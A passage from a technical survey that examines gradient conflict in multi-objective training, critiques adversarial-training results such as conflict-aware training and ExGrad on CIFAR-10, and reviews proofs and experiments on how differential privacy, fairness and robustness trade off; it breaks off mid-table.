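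The penalty rises by the same amount whatever the attack, but whether A has lost any measured protection at $w = 5/3$ depends on the value of $w$ above which the attack it guards against works. If that value is 2, the defence is as good as it was, but if it is 1.5, the protection is gone.

Two terms can also trade off where their gradients do not conflict. At $w = 5$ the gradients of the task loss and of penalty A are 6 and 10, so lowering $w$ reduces both terms, and the gradients conflict only once $w$ drops below 2. Anyone who measured the angle between the gradients only early in training would wrongly conclude that the two terms were compatible.

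At the end of training the opposite mistake is easier to make. With coefficients of 1, 3 and 1, the weighted gradients at $w = 1$ are $-2$ for the task loss, $6$ for A and $-4$ for B. They add up to zero, as they must at any interior minimum, meaning one that does not lie at the edge of a permitted range:

$$\nabla L(\theta) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k \nabla R_k(\theta) = 0$$

At the end of successful training with only one penalty, the gradients of the penalty and the task loss point in exactly opposite directions, unless both are zero. With several penalties, each non-zero gradient must oppose at least one of the others, since the others add up to its negative. Opposing gradients at this stage are therefore expected when training has balanced the terms, and are not a sign of failure.

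In these examples, the lengths of the gradients are more informative than the angle between them. In the two-parameter example, the lengths shrink to zero as training approaches the shared solution, while the angle stays the same. In the one-parameter example, the gradients keep their size and cancel. This difference is harder to see in real training, which estimates gradients from random batches and usually stops short of an exact minimum.

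### When one gradient is much larger

A term can also slow the minimisation of another without opposing it. Let the task loss be $(x-1)^2$ and the weighted penalty $100y^2$. One gradient lies along $x$ and the other along $y$, so their inner product is zero everywhere, and the point $(1,0)$ minimises both. But the penalty is so steep that any step size above 0.01 makes $y$ overshoot by more each time. At a step size of 0.005, $y$ reaches zero in a single step, while the distance from $x$ to 1 shrinks by only 1% per step, so 37% of it remains after 100 steps. Without the penalty, a step size of 0.5 would bring $x$ to 1 in a single step.

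A developer who stopped after 100 steps would see a high task loss and might well attribute it to a trade-off. More steps, or an optimiser that scales each parameter's step separately, would bring the loss down. When both terms depend on the same parameters, separate scaling helps less, and the coefficient largely determines which term the model learns first.

### Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training

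Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, attribute the drop in accuracy from adversarial training to gradient conflict. Many versions of adversarial training minimise a weighted average of the losses on clean and altered images. Xue and colleagues argue that minimising this average cannot come close to the best available compromise, because opposing gradients leave the model stuck in poor local optima, and that the problem worsens as the attack grows stronger.

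Write $g_c$ for the gradient of the clean loss and $g_a$ for that of the loss on altered images. Their measure of conflict is

$$\mu = \|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\,\big(1 - \cos(g_c, g_a)\big)$$

The measure $\mu$ depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as their directions, so it differs from gradient conflict in the usual sense. Two gradients of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 have $\mu = 0.5$, although a small step down either loss lowers both. Two gradients of length 0.1 that point in opposite directions have $\mu = 0.02$. Xue and colleagues combine length and direction deliberately, because they want a low value to mean that both losses have converged and that the gradients agree. A high value may therefore only mean that training has not yet converged.

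Their theorem bounds $\mu$ in terms of the attack's limit $r$. Let $u$ be the change that the attack makes to an image, and let $H$ be the matrix that describes how the clean gradient responds to small changes in the image. The proof has three steps:

1. For a small $u$, the gradient on the altered image is approximately $g_a = g_c + Hu$.
2. The squared distance between the gradients is then $\|Hu\|^2$. Expanding it and rearranging gives $\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|Hu\|^2 - (\|g_c\| - \|g_a\|)^2\big)$.
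3. The subtracted square cannot be negative, so $\mu \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|Hu\|^2$, which is at most a constant times $\|u\|^2$.

If the attack can move the image a total distance of at most $r$, the ceiling on $\mu$ grows with $r^2$. If it can instead change each of $d$ pixel values by up to $r$, Xue and colleagues give a ceiling that grows with $d^2r^2$. This is looser than necessary, because a sum of $d$ squares, each at most $r^2$, is at most $dr^2$. So $d$ can replace $d^2$ in the ceiling, and $d$ is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

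A rising upper bound does not show that conflict rises, because the theorem would still hold if $\mu$ were zero at every limit. The theorem also relies on an approximation for small changes, whereas the worry is about large ones. $H$ is specific to one set of parameters, so a model trained against a stronger attack has a different constant. The argument does not connect $\mu$ to accuracy.

They examine that connection by training a logistic regression to tell handwritten ones from twos, with equal weight on the clean and adversarial losses, at six limits from 0.05 to 0.3. Because the model is linear, they don't need to search for the worst alteration. The attacker shifts every pixel by $r$ in whichever direction lowers the correct digit's score, for a total drop of $r$ times the sum of the absolute weights. As the limit grew, $\mu$ rose almost in proportion to its square, and accuracy fell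 on both clean and altered digits.

This confirms that $\mu$ can grow as expected from the ceiling. It does not show that conflict caused the fall in accuracy, because a larger limit makes the task harder by itself. Poor local optima cannot explain the fall either, because the objective in this experiment is convex and has none. At its minimum, the average clean and adversarial gradients cancel, so one would expect a positive $\mu$ from a run that had found the best solution.

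### The conflict-aware update

The proposed remedy replaces the weighted average with a rule about angles. Let $\phi$ be the cosine between the two gradients and $\gamma$ a threshold, 0.8 in the main experiments. If $\phi$ is above $\gamma$, the model takes a step on the clean gradient alone. Otherwise the rule adds just enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one to bring the cosine between the step and the clean gradient up to $\gamma$:

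$$g_* = g_a + \frac{\|g_a\|\left(\gamma\sqrt{1-\phi^2} - \phi\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\right)}{\|g_c\|\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\; g_c$$

Suppose $g_c = (1, 0)$ and $g_a = (-0.6, 0.8)$, so that $\phi = -0.6$. The fraction is then 1.67 and the conflict-aware step is $(1.07, 0.8)$, whose cosine with the clean gradient is 0.8, as intended. Its inner product with the adversarial gradient is zero, so a small step leaves the adversarial loss unchanged. The plain average, $(0.2, 0.4)$, would lower both losses. If the angle between the gradients were larger, the conflict-aware step would raise the adversarial loss.

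The rule gives priority to clean accuracy, as Xue and colleagues intend. Every step stays within 37 degrees of the gradient that ordinary training would follow, and at $\gamma = 1$ the method becomes ordinary training. When the two gradients are exactly opposite ($\phi = -1$), the formula gives zero, whatever their lengths. This contradicts an extreme example that Xue and colleagues use to support the rule, in which opposite gradients average to zero and training stalls, while the new rule is supposed to keep going. At any minimum of the plain average where the gradients are not zero, they are exactly opposite, so the new rule stalls there too, apart from the random variation between batches that both methods share.

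### The CIFAR-10 results under stronger attacks

The reported gains are nonetheless very large. The table compares $\gamma = 0.8$ with an equally weighted average on ResNet-18, a modest-sized convolutional network. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and its targeted version tries to make the model give an image a chosen wrong label.

| Attack and limit | Conflict-aware | Plain average |
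|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| PGD, 8/255 per pixel | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| PGD, 32/255 per pixel | 70.3% | 38.8% |
| AutoPGD, 8/255 per pixel | 63.0% | 40.0% |
| AutoPGD, 32/255 per pixel | 44.6% | 15.9% |
| Targeted AutoPGD, total distance 0.5 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| Targeted AutoPGD, total distance 1 | 26.1% | 27.6% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 per pixel | 35.2% | not given |

An accuracy of 74% under PGD would be extraordinarily high for this network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports 49% to 52% under 20-step PGD for three standard defences, including TRADES, with the same architecture. The best model in Bunzel's comparison reached 75% under the harder AutoAttack.

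Accuracy falls suspiciously little as the attack limit rises. Quadrupling the limit to 32/255 lets an attacker use every alteration that worked before and many more, so it should do far more damage. Yet the conflict-aware model's accuracy under PGD fell by only another 4 points. This may be partly because PGD, with the training settings of ten steps of 2/255, cannot move a pixel by more than 20/255. But even doubling the limit to 16/255, which is within reach, lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points. The attack seems to have been failing on the baseline too. On ResNet-34, a larger network, the plain-average model kept 54% accuracy under PGD at 32/255 but only 9% under a one-step attack with the same limit, so PGD was missing damaging alterations that the simpler attack found.

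The conflict-aware model's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 35.2%, a drop of 39 points, under AutoAttack, which counts an image as robust only if every attack in the set fails. Gaps are usually much smaller. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.3% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack for a fast training method. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.5% for a ResNet-18 under the full AutoAttack suite, the same as under the suite's AutoPGD attacks alone. The conflict-aware model's 35.2% is also below the 42.4% that Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) measured for a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training at the same limit in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*.

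That comparison uses results from different laboratories, and Xue and colleagues give AutoAttack figures in their CIFAR-10 table only for their own method. The targeted attacks allow a fairer comparison because both models were tested under the same conditions, and the advantage disappears under those attacks. Under AutoAttack, $\gamma$ also behaves much like an ordinary coefficient. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increased clean accuracy from 86.6% to 90.1% and reduced accuracy under attack from 35.2% to 24.7%.

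To test whether their model's gradients were simply hidden from the attacker, Xue and colleagues used Square, an attack that needs no gradients. The conflict-aware model again scored higher, with 73.4% against 68.1%, but an undefended network kept 70.3% accuracy in the same test. In Waheed and colleagues' experiments, an undefended CIFAR-10 model scored 24% under PGD with a tight limit, so this version of Square was too weak to rule out hidden gradients.

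The 27-point gain under PGD is probably mainly an artefact of the attack, though a smaller benefit is possible. On CIFAR-100, where the comparison included AutoAttack, Xue and colleagues found a more limited improvement, and they also report better compromises when fine-tuning pretrained transformers. Their version presented at the British Machine Vision Conference in November 2025 keeps the same main CIFAR-10 table. Even a strong AutoAttack score would not have settled whether the gain was real. Boytsov (2025) built randomised ensembles of models that scored 90.8% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but 18.2% under an attack adapted to them.

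### Whether removing gradient conflict helps

If opposing gradients caused the loss of accuracy or protection, removing the opposition should restore some of what was lost. Waseda and colleagues tested this on a different penalty, which pulls a network's representations of a clean image and its altered copy towards each other. On average, the penalty's gradient was almost perpendicular to the classification loss's gradient, and the two pushed more than 40% of individual parameters in opposite directions. They traced the opposition to the half of the penalty that moves the clean image's representation towards the altered one. The other half, which moves the altered image's representation towards the clean one, did little harm.

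Deleting the harmful half raised the cosine from 0.06 to 0.68 on a ResNet-18, but clean accuracy fell from 82.9% to 82.5% and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.5% to 45.2%. Waseda and colleagues suggest that the deletion also weakened the penalty, so the two representations became less similar.

Changing how the networks used batch normalisation helped more. Batch normalisation layers rescale internal signals by their average and spread across the batch, and clean and altered images had been sharing these statistics. Keeping separate statistics for each kind of image during training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.2% to 47.3% on a larger network, while the cosine went from 0.03 to 0.01. Once the statistics were separate, removing the gradient conflict brought a modest gain. On the ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 84.4% to 85.5% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.0% to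 49.3%. Gradient conflict was therefore probably a small part of the problem, and removing it helped only after the larger fault, the shared statistics, was fixed.

Studies of models that learn several tasks at once report similar results, though none concerns defences. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted the pairs of task gradients with a negative cosine in each epoch and found that the count did not track performance well. *ForkMerge* (2023) compared single updates from the same half-trained model and found that an extra task sometimes did more damage when its gradient agreed closely with the main task's. Whether the extra task helped or harmed depended heavily on its coefficient.

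Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding--Generation Trade-off?*, ran the most systematic test. They trained small transformers to answer questions about grids of coloured cells and to produce such grids from descriptions. The 63 runs combined seven ways of merging the gradients, three mixtures of data and three random seeds. Conflict early in training had a rank correlation of $-0.20$ with the final average of the two accuracies (95% interval $-0.46$ to $0.08$). In further runs they removed a growing share of the opposing component from one gradient at each step. Removing all of it changed the average accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, against a spread of 3.7 points between seeds.

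The experiment is weak evidence about severe conflict because the untreated runs had little conflict to remove, averaging 0.005 on a scale where direct opposition would score 1. It is more useful as evidence about how to detect failed runs. With one merging method, the model never learned to produce grids, yet the cosine between its gradients was an unremarkable 0.002. The ratio of the gradients' lengths was unusual, because the gradient of the task that the model had failed to learn remained large. Among runs that learned to produce grids, that ratio predicted nothing, so it is little use for judging how good a compromise a model has reached. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat it as a warning of outright failure.

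Counts of conflicting steps should also be compared with the rate expected from unrelated losses, which is about 50%. Two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, and their cosine is negative about half the time. *AcrossVAM2.0* (2026) adapts a video generator with an additional loss for tracking points between frames. The gradient of this loss opposed the main gradient in 41% to 58% of the last 100 steps, depending on the seed, while the average cosine was within 0.004 of zero. The paper interprets this as frequent conflict that the average conceals, and as a reason to correct each step separately, but unrelated losses would produce similar results.

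### Measuring an update's effect instead of its angle

*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the angle between two gradients shows only how they relate to each other, while a developer wants to know whether a step makes the model harder to attack. The method therefore measures the margin on altered images, which is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. A positive margin means that the attack has failed.

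For each batch, ExGrad works as follows:

1. Compute three gradients: one on the clean images, one on altered images, and one on altered images after also nudging the network's weights in a harmful direction. The last comes from an existing defence called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP).
2. Take a small trial step along each gradient, record how the margins change, and return to the original parameters.
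3. Choose three coefficients that add up to 1 and give the best predicted margins, with extra weight on images whose margins are small or negative. The root of the sum of their squares may not exceed a radius $R$, and a coefficient may be negative.
4. Take one real step along the combined gradient.

With $R = 0.8$, the coefficient of the clean gradient was negative in 58% of batches in the first epoch and soon in nearly all of them. The combined step still usually pointed partly along the clean gradient, so the negative coefficient alone does not show that clean accuracy and robustness pull in opposite directions. Over the last 50 epochs, the step had a component against the clean gradient in none of the batches at $R = 0.8$, in 0.9% at $R = 1$ and in 22% at $R = 1.2$.

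A small example shows how both can be true. Let the clean gradient be $(1,0)$ and an adversarial gradient be $(1,1)$. Their inner product is positive, so there is no gradient conflict. With coefficients of $-0.3$ and $1.3$, the combined step is $(1, 1.3)$, which still lowers the clean loss because subtracting the clean gradient removes only some of the clean progress that the adversarial gradient contains.

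That subtraction lowers clean accuracy. When Ye and colleagues fixed the clean coefficient by hand at 0.1, 0, $-0.1$ and $-0.2$, accuracy under PGD rose from 55.5% to 57.4% and clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 81.2%. The two accuracies trade off here even though the gradients appear to mostly agree, so a method that corrects only negative cosines would have changed little.

The comparison with AWP on CIFAR-10 again depends on the attack.

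| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 82.6% | 56.5% | 51.1% |
| ExGrad, $R = 0.8$ | 83.8% | 56.5% | 51.3% |
| ExGrad, $R = 1.0$ | 81.2% | 59.0% | 50.7% |
| ExGrad, $R = 1.2$ | 79.8% | 59.2% | 50.0% |

At $R = 1$ the method gains 2.5 points under PGD and loses 0.4 under AutoAttack. The trial steps measure margins on images that PGD has altered, so the coefficients suit that attack, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the attack. For every method, they also kept the version of the model with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set. This inflates the PGD scores and leaves no unused data for the final comparison.

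Unlike the conflict-aware method, ExGrad keeps its gains under AutoAttack on harder data. On CIFAR-100 with $R = 0.8$, clean accuracy rose from 54.0% to 57.8% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.8% to 27.5%, averaged over three seeds. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.2 points higher than AWP's but only 0.6 points higher than that of plain adversarial training, a difference about the size of the variation between seeds. Its clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower than that of plain adversarial training. Each epoch took 45% longer than with AWP.

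## Whether privacy, fairness and robustness must conflict

Opposing gradients do not show whether another method could meet both aims. Settling that requires either a proof that no method can or an example of one that does. There is a proof that privacy and fairness conflict, but it covers only guarantees that allow no exceptions. Robustness and fairness conflict on some data but not on others. Robustness and privacy are hard to combine in practice, although privacy does not rule out robustness in principle.

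### Pure privacy and guaranteed fairness

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, tried to prove that differential privacy can rule out exactly equal error rates between groups, even for an algorithm that knows the whole population. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in the argument. The proof needs a fair classifier to become unfair when the population is slightly altered, with true-positive rates (the share of people deserving the favourable decision who get it) of $1/4 - \tau$ and $1/4 + \tau$ in the two groups. Both rates are actually 1 in the altered population, so the classifier is still fair.

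Agarwal nevertheless believed the claim and proved a stronger one by another route. The theorem has these premises:

- The algorithm satisfies differential privacy with $\delta = 0$, known as pure differential privacy. The budget $\varepsilon$ can be any finite number.
- The algorithm has to work on any population, however strange.
- Every classifier that it could possibly output must be at least approximately fair to the population in question. "Fair" can mean demographic parity, equalised odds or equal opportunity, which requires equal true-positive rates.

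Under these premises, the algorithm can output only constant classifiers, which make the same decision for everyone. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the algorithm outputs a classifier $h$ with some positive probability. If the data change slightly, pure privacy lets that probability shrink by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, so it stays above zero.
2. A chain of small changes connects any population to any other. The algorithm therefore has some chance of outputting $h$ on every population.
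3. Since every possible output must be fair, $h$ must be fair to every population.
4. If $h$ is not constant, it refuses some kind of person in one group and approves some kind of person in the other. Imagine a population made up of just those two kinds, in which nearly everyone whom $h$ refuses would repay a loan and nearly everyone whom it approves would not. The true-positive rate is 0 in one group and 1 in the other, so $h$ is unfair there.

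*The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2022) has a similar theorem, that a model with pure differential privacy and a small enough gap in risk between groups can achieve only trivial performance.

The third premise is the easiest to relax, because few developers need a guarantee without any exceptions. Suppose an algorithm must choose among 1,000 candidate classifiers. It scores each by its error rate plus its equal opportunity gap on the training data, so a low score is good, and no single record can change a score by more than 0.001. The exponential mechanism, a standard tool in differential privacy, picks a candidate with score $s$ with probability proportional to

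$$\exp\left(-\frac{\varepsilon s}{2 \times 0.001}\right)$$

This satisfies pure differential privacy. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the chosen classifier scores within 0.023 of the best with at least 99% probability. A candidate that scores 0.5 worse than the best can also be chosen, so the theorem's third premise fails, but the probability of this is below 1 in $10^{108}$.

Cummings and colleagues prove the general result that a private learner can be accurate and approximately fair with high probability, and they give an efficient algorithm for such a learner.

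Relaxing the first premise also helps. With $\delta > 0$, an output with a small enough probability on one dataset may have a probability of zero on a neighbouring one, so the proof's first step fails. DP-SGD has $\delta > 0$, so the theorem does not apply to it. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) presents two algorithms that combine this weaker form of privacy with equalised odds. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) points out that these algorithms do not contradict the impossibility result. The trade-off can be milder if the model is allowed to use a person's group when making a decision, but that is a form of unequal treatment, so it may be unacceptable.

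With enough data, the extra unfairness due to privacy can be very small. *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications* (2024) adjusts private classifiers towards demographic parity, using noisy estimates of how often they approve each group. For two groups of equal size, with $n$ records in all and a budget of $\varepsilon$ for each estimate, the expected parity gap is at most

$$\frac{4}{n\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

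With 10,000 records and $\varepsilon = 1$, the first term, from the privacy noise, is 0.04 percentage points. The second, from sampling error, is 1.4 points and would be present even without privacy protection.

### Equal opportunity without any privacy

Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, show that on some data exact equal opportunity leaves only trivial accuracy even without a privacy requirement. One of their examples, retold here with loan applicants, has two groups and one yes-or-no feature:

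| Group | Feature | Share of all applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | no | 37.5% | 45% |
| a | yes | 12.5% | 75% |
| b | no | 25% | 75% |
| b | yes | 25% | 80% |

The most accurate rule refuses only the applicants in the first row and is right 68.75% of the time. But among applicants who would repay, it approves everyone in group b and only 36% of those in group a. To equalise these rates while still refusing the first row, the lender would have to refuse most of group b, and accuracy would drop to 52%. Approving everyone satisfies equal opportunity and is right 65% of the time, and Pinzón and colleagues show that no fair rule is more accurate.

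The example depends on outcomes being uncertain, so that no predictor can be perfect. Pinzón and colleagues also give a condition under which equal opportunity and useful accuracy are compatible on uncertain data. If a private, fair model is barely better than a constant one, a developer should therefore check how accurate a fair model could be without privacy before concluding that the privacy defence is the cause.

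### Unequal accuracy losses under DP-SGD

The impossibility theorem does not cover DP-SGD, but DP-SGD often reduces accuracy much more for some groups than for others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found this in several tasks, including classifying faces, tweets and wildlife photographs. In their most detailed experiment, they trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with only 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Without differential privacy, the network reached 97% accuracy on eights and 99% on twos. With DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 6.23$, accuracy was 77% on eights and 98% on twos.

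They also tested clipping and noise separately, and either one alone reduced accuracy on eights only to 93%. A random batch of 256 images contains two or three eights, and the network learns them slowly, so their gradients stay large. Clipping alone shortens these gradients but doesn't change their direction. Noise alone does little harm because the unclipped gradients are much longer than the noise. With both, the eights' gradients are cut to about the same length as the noise, and the network can barely learn from them. More training did not close the gap and used up more of the privacy budget. Larger batches narrowed the gap but increased $\varepsilon$.

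Group size is not the only cause of unequal accuracy. The model classified reptiles, one of the smaller wildlife classes, well with and without privacy. The private version of a language model trained on text from Reddit users did better than the ordinary version for people with extremely small vocabularies, because it tended to predict very common words.

In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022), Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues trace most of the unequal loss to the way clipping changes the direction of the batch gradient. Suppose nine examples each have the gradient $(1, 0)$ and one example from a small group has $(0, 9)$. Clipping each gradient to length 1 changes their sum from $(9, 9)$ to $(9, 1)$, so a step of the same length lowers the small group's loss only about a sixth as much. A higher learning rate could compensate if clipping only shortened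 the sum, but no learning rate can correct the direction.

Esipova and colleagues compared clipping's effects on the length and direction of the batch gradient by training networks, without added noise, on a version of MNIST with few eights. Accuracy on eights was 93.5% when they kept only the effect on length and 84.1% when they kept only the effect on direction. The gap was much smaller for twos, at 99.0% and 96.8%.

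Their remedy builds on an earlier method that divides every gradient by the same number, which is larger than the length of the longest gradient in the batch. In the example above, dividing by 9 gives $(1, 1)$, which keeps the original direction. Esipova and colleagues adjust the divisor during training using a noisy count of the gradients whose length exceeds it, and they clip those gradients. The method needs no group labels. The table shows accuracy on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 5.90$ and on celebrity photographs, which the network sorted by gender, at $\varepsilon = 2.49$. In the photographs, people with glasses are the smaller group and are harder to classify.

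| Training method | Digit 2 | Digit 8 | No glasses | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 98.0% | 84.3% | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| DP-SGD | 89.0% | 26.3% | 86.5% | 74.0% |
| Fixed scaling | 90.6% | 62.0% | 93.1% | 82.5% |
| Adaptive scaling | 92.0% | 65.5% | 94.2% | 84.5% |

Adaptive scaling reduced the accuracy loss on eights from 58 points to 19, and on people with glasses from 16 points to 5. Accuracy improved for every group at essentially the same privacy budget. Much of the loss therefore came from how DP-SGD clips gradients, not from privacy itself. In the two MNIST experiments, DP-SGD's accuracy on eights was 77% in one and 26% in the other, despite similar privacy budgets and similarly few eights, which also suggests that the method contributed to the loss.

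Direction probably isn't the whole explanation. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, clipping without noise lowered accuracy by only 4 points, and the large drop appeared when they added noise. Uniform scaling shrinks the useful signal while the noise stays the same. In the ten-example batch, the sum has length 9.1 after ordinary clipping but only 1.4 after scaling. Esipova and colleagues note that their method addresses only the unfairness that privacy adds, so any bias in the original model remains.

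Some of the loss may be unavoidable when the data contain many rare subpopulations. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) prove in *How unfair is private learning?* that on such long-tailed data an algorithm cannot be private, accurate overall and accurate on minority subpopulations all at once. A private algorithm must behave much the same with or without any single record, so it can learn little about an unusual kind of person who appears in only one. They also show that accepting lower overall accuracy can restore fairness under strict privacy.

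### Why a group penalty breaks per-example clipping

DP-SGD needs each gradient to depend on one record only, but a parity penalty ties together all the records in a batch.

In the earlier batch of eight loan applicants, the penalty's gradient was $+0.15$ for each probability in group $a$ and $-0.15$ for each one in group $b$. Removing applicant a1, whose probability was 0.9, lowers the average in group $a$ from 0.65 to 0.57. This changes the gradient for all seven remaining applicants, to $+0.144$ for the three in group $a$ and $-0.108$ for the four in group $b$.

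Clipping each of the eight gradients to length $C$ does not prevent this. In the worst case, each of the other seven gradients could reverse direction, a change of $2C$ each. Adding the loss of the missing gradient, the sum could move by as much as $15C$, whereas the noise is designed to hide a change of $C$. In a batch of 256 the worst case is $511C$, and noise large enough to hide that would overwhelm the gradient.

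A developer might try to balance the groups before training instead. Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier*, show that this can use up privacy too. They analyse a filter that drops records until the demographic parity gap in the training data is at most $\gamma$. Adding or removing one person can change which other people the filter keeps. For two groups, the privacy budget grows by a factor of up to

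$$2 + \left\lceil \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. At $\gamma = 0.05$ the factor is 3, so a training procedure with $\varepsilon = 3$ has a guarantee of only $\varepsilon = 9$ once the filter is included. The filter may leak less in practice, because this is an upper bound.

### Measuring the penalty on public data

Yaghini and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the fairness penalty on a separate public dataset. Their FairDP-SGD clips and adds noise to the task loss gradients of the private records as usual. The penalty uses no additional privacy budget because it depends only on public records and the model's current parameters, which are already differentially private. The public records do not need correct labels, but they must include each person's group. They should resemble the private data, or the model may be fair only to the population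 the public data represents.

The penalty did not produce very small gaps at a useful accuracy, so Yaghini and colleagues added a rule that withholds some decisions. The system counts its decisions for each group and gives no answer when one would push the parity gap above the limit. On UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, they predicted gender and measured parity between racial groups. With a gap of 0.01 at $\varepsilon = 8$, FairDP-SGD was 81.2% accurate and answered 72% of queries. With a gap of 0.1 at $\varepsilon = 10$, it was 81.3% accurate and answered 96%. The smaller gap mainly reduced the share of queries answered and hardly changed accuracy. A lender or hospital would still have to decide the unanswered cases somehow, and the figures do not include the errors or unfairness of those decisions.

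Their second method, FairPATE, trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the private data. The teachers vote on labels for public records, with noise added to the votes, and a "student" model learns from the resulting labels. FairPATE rejects a vote that would widen the parity gap too far, and the student applies the same limit when it makes decisions. With a parity gap of 0.01 at $\varepsilon = 8.65$, it reached 83.8% accuracy on UTKFace and answered 78% of queries. It generally outperformed FairDP-SGD when the privacy budget was high and the fairness limit strict, though Yaghini and colleagues say more tuning might improve FairDP-SGD.

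### Rewriting the penalty as a sum

Lowy, Razaviyayn and Gupta (2022), in *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning*, keep the penalty on the private data but rewrite it so that it splits into one part per record. The squared difference between two averages shows how this works. For any number $D$,

$$D^2 = \max_w\,(2wD - w^2)$$

and the maximum is at $w = D$. Let $D$ be the difference between the groups' average probabilities. If $s_i$ is applicant $i$'s probability and $c_i$ is $+2$ in group $a$ and $-2$ in group $b$, then in the batch of eight

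$$D^2 = \max_w \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big(2w\,c_i s_i - w^2\big)$$

At $w = 0.30$ this gives 0.09, the same penalty as before. While $w$ is fixed, each applicant's part depends only on that applicant's own probability and group, and on the group sizes, which determine the 2. The other applicants' probabilities affect it only through $w$. Training alternates between improving the model and updating $w$, with noise in both steps.

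Lowy and colleagues use a more general penalty that measures how much a model's predictions depend on group membership. It handles several groups and labels, and a version of it works for equalised odds. They prove that training approaches a point where the objective's gradient is close to zero. For a network with $d$ parameters and $n$ records, the expected squared length of the gradient at the end is at most a constant times

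$$\frac{\sqrt{d\,\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}$$

Doubling the number of records helps as much as doubling the privacy budget, while a network 100 times larger needs ten times as many records for the same bound. A neural network's gradient can be near zero even when the solution is not the best one.

They tested the method with logistic regression on four datasets, at privacy budgets from 0.5 to 9. At equal accuracy, the method's demographic parity violation was on average 80% smaller than that of an earlier private method. It also worked on a convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters that sorted faces from five racial groups into nine age groups. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, mostly predicted the same age group for everyone.

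The privacy guarantee in these results is narrower than that of ordinary DP-SGD because, by default, it protects only the record of a person's group, such as race or gender. The method can be extended to protect all of the person's data, but this requires more noise. The face experiment used privacy budgets from 10 to 100, and even at 10 the factor $e^\varepsilon$ is about 22,000. Lowy and colleagues have shown that batch-level fairness and private training can work together, but at this scale the formal guarantee is very weak.

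### Whether fairness training exposes more records

Yaghini, Lowy and their colleagues' fairness defences come with a privacy guarantee. Most others do not, and they might make membership inference easier. Chang and Shokri (2021) found that they did, mainly in decision trees. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) returned to the question in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, using neural networks that made yes-or-no predictions about faces. They trained more than 400 models on three datasets with five fairness methods, and attacked them in up to six ways. They deliberately unbalanced the training data, with nine people from the majority group for every one from the minority.

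Existing attacks usually did worse against the fair models than against the biased ones. Fairness training made the networks less confident about most of their training records, which left attackers less to exploit for membership inference. It also removed information about the sensitive attribute, such as a person's gender, from the networks' internal features, which made that attribute harder for attackers to infer.

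Tian and colleagues then gave the attacker access to the biased model as well as the fair one. Fairness training had usually raised the prediction scores of majority-group training records and lowered those of minority-group ones, while records outside the training set showed no such split. Attacks that exploited this pattern by comparing the two models were better than existing attacks at inferring both membership and sensitive attributes. An attacker could make this comparison if a company replaced a biased model with a fairer one and the attacker had saved the old model's predictions.

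The leak comes from releasing two related models, so a company that only ever released the fair one would avoid it. The result shows that testing the fair model alone can miss a real risk, not that fairness inherently reduces privacy. Tian and colleagues also found that existing attacks are weak on yes-or-no classifiers in general, because the output contains so little information. The fair models' apparent resistance may therefore partly reflect weak tests.

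### Robustness and fairness move the boundary in opposite directions

*Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) compares the most accurate, the fairest and the most robust classifiers in a simplified setting. On average, the fair classifier's decision boundary is closest to the data and the robust classifier's is farthest away. As the coefficient on the fairness penalty rises, this average distance shrinks, so an attacker can change an input's classification with a smaller alteration.

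A one-dimensional example gives the same ordering. Two equally common classes are normally distributed, class A with mean $-2$ and standard deviation 1, and class B with mean $2$ and standard deviation 2. The classifier predicts A below some threshold and B above it, and an attacker can shift any input by 1.

| Goal | Threshold | Clean accuracy | Gap between classes | Accuracy under attack | Average distance |
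|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest clean accuracy | −0.34 | 91.5% | 7.3 points | 74.7% | 2.14 |
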